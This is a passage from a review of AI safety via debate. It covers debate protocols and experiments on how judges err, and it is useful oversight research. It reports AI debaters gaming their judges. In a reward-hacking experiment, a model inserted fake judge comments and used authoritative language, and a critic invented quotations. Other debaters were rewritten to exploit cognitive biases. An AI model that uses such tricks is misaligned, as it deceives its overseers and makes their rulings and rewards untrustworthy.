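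If a stable breakdown exists and Alice can answer every smaller claim in it, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff below this level, and it takes only moderately more computing power than hers. The extra computing power grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step, so each step must have only a few. The limit on dishonest payoffs holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still profit from a false answer to a particular one.

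Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the judge makes no errors and treat the final ruling as the truth. That ruling carries the largest payoff because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest payoff is 1/256, while the last ruling alone can be worth a full point. If the judge is systematically wrong about something, Bob does best by predicting the ruling instead of the truth, and the debate will tend towards whatever answer the judge's rulings imply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work and refer to Irving's proposal.

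Stability limits the effect of random errors. If each final ruling has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and ρ is 4, wrong rulings cause a wrong verdict on the main claim at most 6.4 per cent of the time after three levels. The same calculation gives no useful limit for targeted errors, because the chance of a wrong ruling on the targeted questions is 100 per cent.

### Choosing a claim at random

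*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a random choice. Suppose Alice argues that most published papers on a subject support a method by claiming that two thirds of them do. If most papers do not support it, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she wrongly counted.

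If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the method, one wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses. The table shows how the odds depend on her margin.

| Alice's argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
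| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| It needs all 99 papers | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

In the last column, ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, which equals the stability number in prover-estimator debate. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of claims that would overturn the conclusion if reversed has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight for all the claims is ρ. Bob then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the claims she has misstated form one of these sets, so he picks a misstated claim with probability at least 1/ρ. This works for any agreed way of combining the smaller claims, not only majority votes.

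The debate continues on the claim that Bob picked, and after d rounds the judge rules on a final claim. A false main claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so 293 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99 per cent probability. If each claim breaks down into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would take about 970,000 rulings. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives this guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

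Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, then being right 99 per cent of the time takes at least 0.98ρ^d consultations of human judgement. For the example, that is 63. The bound applies even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. With fewer consultations, there is always some set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion but that Bob and the judge are unlikely to look into. (An older protocol needs only one ruling from the judge, but the debaters then have to work through the entire argument.)

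### What a wrong ruling does to the random choice

Li and colleagues assume that the judge's ruling on a final claim is correct by definition. Their protocol still makes it harder for a dishonest Alice to exploit the judge's errors. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, she has to misstate at least 17 claims at every level, which comes to 17³ = 4,913 final claims over three levels. If Bob picks at random, she is certain to escape only if the judge is wrong about all of them. In the earlier debate, where every small claim had to be true, one wrong ruling was enough for her to escape.

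As long as the judge is right, honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, so the protocol doesn't need to make him choose at random. Once the judge can err, a dishonest Bob needs only one wrong ruling, so he has a reason to steer the debate toward questions the judge is likely to get wrong. The protocol could prevent this by making the random choice itself, since anyone can compute the weights.

Even then, the judge's errors would make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the random choice lands on a bad question in 1 per cent of debates. An honest Alice then loses about one debate in 100, while a dishonest Alice loses about one in 64. A single loss no longer shows that the claim is false, and telling the two rates apart would take thousands of debates.

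A smaller fraction of wrong rulings is also enough to overturn a deeper argument. With 66 true claims out of 99 at every level, an opponent who can choose the errors needs 17 per cent of the final rulings to be wrong for one level, 3 per cent for two and 0.5 per cent for three. With unanimous support at every level, the figures are 51, 26 and 13 per cent, which still fall towards zero as levels are added. So no fixed fraction of chosen errors is safe at every depth for arguments built from majority votes, much as no fixed fraction of lies is safe for single-digit questions about sets of every size.

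### One AI system and random spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without the second debater. It considers computations that consult a person or a database many times and whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In the simplest version, a single AI system runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. The system sends the person checking the work a short code that fixes the record, so it cannot change an answer later. It then proves cryptographically that the recorded answers lead to the stated result.

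The checker only has to make sure that most of the recorded answers are right, which it can do by checking 2/ε of them at random, or 200 if ε is 1 per cent. If at most 1 per cent of the answers are false, the result is still correct. If more are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 13 per cent, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such shortcut works for every computation. When the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to look at all of them.

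Their condition is closely related to fractional block sensitivity. A claim with two-thirds support can still hold when almost a sixth of the answers are wrong, so if errors do overturn it, a uniform spot check finds a false answer at least about one time in six. Li and colleagues get one in four from the same example because Bob checks only the papers that Alice counts as support.

The fraction ε covers false answers in the AI system's record, while the checker's rulings are assumed to be correct. Part of ε could instead cover the judge's errors. Suppose the result stays correct when up to 3 per cent of the answers are wrong, and the judge is wrong on 1 per cent of the questions in the computation. A record that differs from the judge's answers in at most 2 per cent of places then still gives the right result, and 100 spot checks are enough to test for that. An honest AI system would have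 to record what the judge would say, even where the judge is wrong.

This use of ε is closer to the game than Irving's, because the fraction applies to the questions in one particular computation. The procedure is also fixed in advance, so the AI system cannot design an argument around the judge's weaknesses. The system could still influence later questions by giving a false answer to an earlier one, but the definition of ε accounts for this.

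Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks tolerant of errors by rephrasing each question or taking the majority view of several people. This adds the redundancy that a single ruling lacks, provided the phrasings or people do not all produce errors on the same question. Chen and colleagues have not tested how many realistic tasks meet their condition.

They also have a method that needs only one check, even for computations that cannot tolerate any errors. The answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, so that a false record would disagree with the polynomial almost everywhere. Each answer then gives information about all the others, as in a good error-correcting code. The checker must be able to get the correct value at any point of the polynomial, so this method also assumes that the judge makes no errors.

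### Counting wrong verdicts

None of these results proves that debaters can always reach the right answer if the fraction of wrong rulings stays below some threshold. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, allow the judge to be wrong but measure the effect of its errors differently. They study debaters who must learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. In each round, the debaters propose an answer to a new question, exchange arguments and hear the verdict, but they never find out whether their answer was right.

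Suppose the best strategy without random choices gives at most d wrong answers with a perfectly reliable judge, however long the training lasts. If k verdicts are wrong, there are cases in which every strategy gives a number of wrong answers proportional to kd. Debaters who cooperate and choose partly at random can always keep the expected number to 16kd or less. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, when many labels are wrong, each wrong label adds only about one mistake. A wrong verdict can do more harm in debate because the debaters have no correct answers to compare it with.

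In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, each debate has four possible pairs of argument and reply. Three lead the judge to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict, but the debaters don't know which pair misleads the judge, and it can change with every question. If the judge otherwise makes no errors, cooperating debaters can expect fewer than nine wrong answers in total. If a third of the verdicts are corrupted, on average, the debaters can do no better than guess. Three quarters of the remaining two thirds are right, which is half of all verdicts, so the verdicts carry no information.

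The one third here comes from the three-in-four odds in this example, and a different example would give a different fraction. It is unrelated to Berlekamp's limit for the game.

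## Experiments on how debate judges err

Most of the protocols in the previous section treat the judge's ruling as correct, so their value in practice depends on how real judges err. A judge's mistakes may be independent, like Rényi's random errors. Many judges may share the same mistake, or debaters may learn which arguments mislead the judge. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether different judges err on the same questions, whether a judge repeats an error when ruling again, and whether errors increase as debaters train against the judge. However, most experiments measure only the judge's average accuracy.

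### Two judges who are right 90 per cent of the time

In an invented example, two judges each get 90 per cent of 1,000 questions right. The first errs at random, with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on any question. The second always gets the same 100 questions wrong. The table shows how often each judge reaches a wrong verdict, assuming that the debater knows at least one question the second judge gets wrong.

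| | Random slips | Fixed blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Random question, one ruling | 10% | 10% |
| Random question, majority of five rulings | 0.9% | 10% |
| Question chosen by the debater, one ruling | 10% | 100% |
| Question chosen by the debater, majority of five rulings | 0.9% | 100% |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the first row, where the two judges look the same. The other rows depend on the judge's *exploitability*, how much its error rate rises when a debater chooses what the judge sees.

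A judge can also have a blind spot for a way of arguing. Suppose a third judge accepts any argument that contains a certain phrase and otherwise makes no mistakes. If 10 per cent of wrong arguments happen to contain the phrase, the judge catches the other 90 per cent, but it catches none once debaters learn to use the phrase every time.

### What the averages show

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about texts that only the debaters could read. They reported that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further.

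*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each. On every task, judges did better after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were clearly more accurate after a debate than without help only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the advantage was small or absent. Stronger debaters again raised judge accuracy, but by less than in Khan's experiment. Kenton and colleagues did not train the debaters, so they could not see what debaters would learn to do to a judge.

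*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on similar reading questions and found that the judge became more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the AI system criticising an answer is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

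*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 507 human judges and more than 75,000 rulings by AI models. The judges first chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject, such as nuclear fusion or images of black holes. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges chose again.

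| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the changes after debate are statistically significant except the one for Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. But the group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended with 53 right answers, which is not clearly better than guessing. After consultancy, people were no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

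These debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned to them and could not look for a question that the judge would get wrong. Carro and colleagues point out that their results are about average cases, not worst cases.

### Mistakes that judges share

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best panel of three 89.61 per cent. If three judges as good as the best one erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 97 per cent of the time. *SLMJury* attributes the tiny gain to the top judges sharing most of their mistakes. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for everyone. These judges were not ruling on debates between AI systems, and no one had trained a system to mislead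 them.

There is too little evidence to tell whether human judges err independently or together. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all, and took each group's majority vote. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. A majority of three such people would be right about 63 per cent of the time if they erred independently, and 59 per cent if they always erred together. The actual majorities were right 62.5 per cent of the time, closer to the figure for independent errors, but with only 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

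The same researchers also built panels in which the AI judges were certain to share a mistake. Every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. In panels of three, the judges with the true belief were right 97 per cent of the time after the debate, and those with the false belief were right only 4 per cent of the time. The majority vote therefore depended almost entirely on which belief most of the panel held, and enlarging the panel from three to seven gave no reliable improvement.

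Discussion among identical judges did not help either. When one judge in a panel of three disagreed with the other two, it abandoned a right answer 26 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 18 per cent of the time. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models alone.

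People who rely on the same AI system can make the same mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that such reliance explained part of an earlier success, in which people chatting with a language model had answered questions better than either could alone. When they reanalysed the transcripts, they found that on general-knowledge questions people had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Longer conversations may just reflect harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. People who follow that strategy all go wrong on the questions that they can't answer themselves and the model gets wrong.

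In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of the constructed language Lojban. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered each question in detail, and participants could check the answers online. Half of the participants also received questions from the same model to guide their research, but this brought no overall benefit. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

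The main experiment did not include debates, but an earlier one with 192 people included a very short form of debate, in which the model wrote one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, people who chatted with it 69 per cent, and people who also read the two arguments 73 per cent. The hypotheses for the main experiment were about the two groups' average results, not whether participants missed the same questions.

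### Arguments written to exploit a bias

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an argument could change the verdict. In the experiment, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, an AI model had rewritten one side to exploit a known bias. The rewritten arguments were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies or relied on the first information the reader had seen.

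The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four styles had similar effects, between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any single style.

Average accuracy would hide this weakness because the rewritten side defended the truth in half of the debates and a falsehood in the other half, so the effects largely cancel. If people would otherwise split evenly, the true side would win 58.6 per cent of the time when it used the style and 41.4 per cent when its opponent did, for an average of 50. A dishonest debater would use the style only for the false side, so accuracy in this example would be 41.4 per cent.

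Only about 30 per cent of people correctly identified the side with the biased arguments. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so part of the gap may be because some stories were easier than others.

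Liu and colleagues had also selected the debates for their effect. Before the study, six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. This is a crude version of how a debater might try out arguments in training and keep those that work. The 8.6 points therefore describe rewritten arguments that had already worked on an AI judge, not typical ones. The results do not show whether people would repeat their errors, because no one judged a debate twice, or whether the errors fell on the same debates, because the main analysis pools all the debates. The researchers also told the AI models which styles to use, so they did not test whether debaters would discover those styles in training.

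### Judges under pressure from training

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used selection to imitate training. For each problem, an AI model wrote 50 solutions, a weaker model acting as judge scored how likely each was to be correct, and the researchers favoured those with the highest scores. On ten programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. The judge must have given some wrong solutions especially high scores. Random noise that affected right and wrong solutions equally would not have made the selected solutions less often correct, because the right ones would still have scored higher on average.

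Adding a critic to point out flaws before the judge scored the solution removed this effect on the programming problems. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. The main results come from only 28 problems in three subjects. Selection also cannot produce a trick that a system learns on one problem and applies to the next.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a judge during real training. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the problems' known answers to check the judge but not to reward the model. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the model also played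 Bob, who criticised the solution and earned a reward if the judge rejected it.

Without Bob, the judge's rulings became steadily less reliable. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. She learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

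With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Slower learning may explain part of this stability, because the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of its training on Alice's solutions. But when the researchers matched players from different stages of training, Alice and Bob both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40 per cent of the steps, so slower learning probably doesn't explain all of it.

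This experiment is also the best evidence on repeated rulings. The judge ruled eight times on every solution, and Alice's reward was the average. If each ruling independently had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, five or more of the eight would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. But Alice's tricks earned high rewards for wrong answers, so most of the eight rulings repeated the error. Kenton and colleagues report the average rewards but not how often the eight rulings agreed.

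The judge's errors also carried over between problems. The model scored much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, but this gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's exploitable errors may be similar on all questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, this judge resembles the invented judge that accepts anything containing a certain phrase, and its errors would not stay within a small fraction ε of the questions.

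Bob can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured long arguments, so Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters who train without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They also describe another team's experiment, on easier problems, in which Alice's solutions improved but Bob learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticism.

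The judge was easier to deceive when the researchers weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. In these debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. The judge was more reliable when Alice could reply, even though she responded with capital letters and accusations of her own.

An honest and well-informed debater may still fail to correct the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. This Bob improved only slowly, although another version, rewarded for classifying the solutions himself, learned to do so reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's rulings were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.
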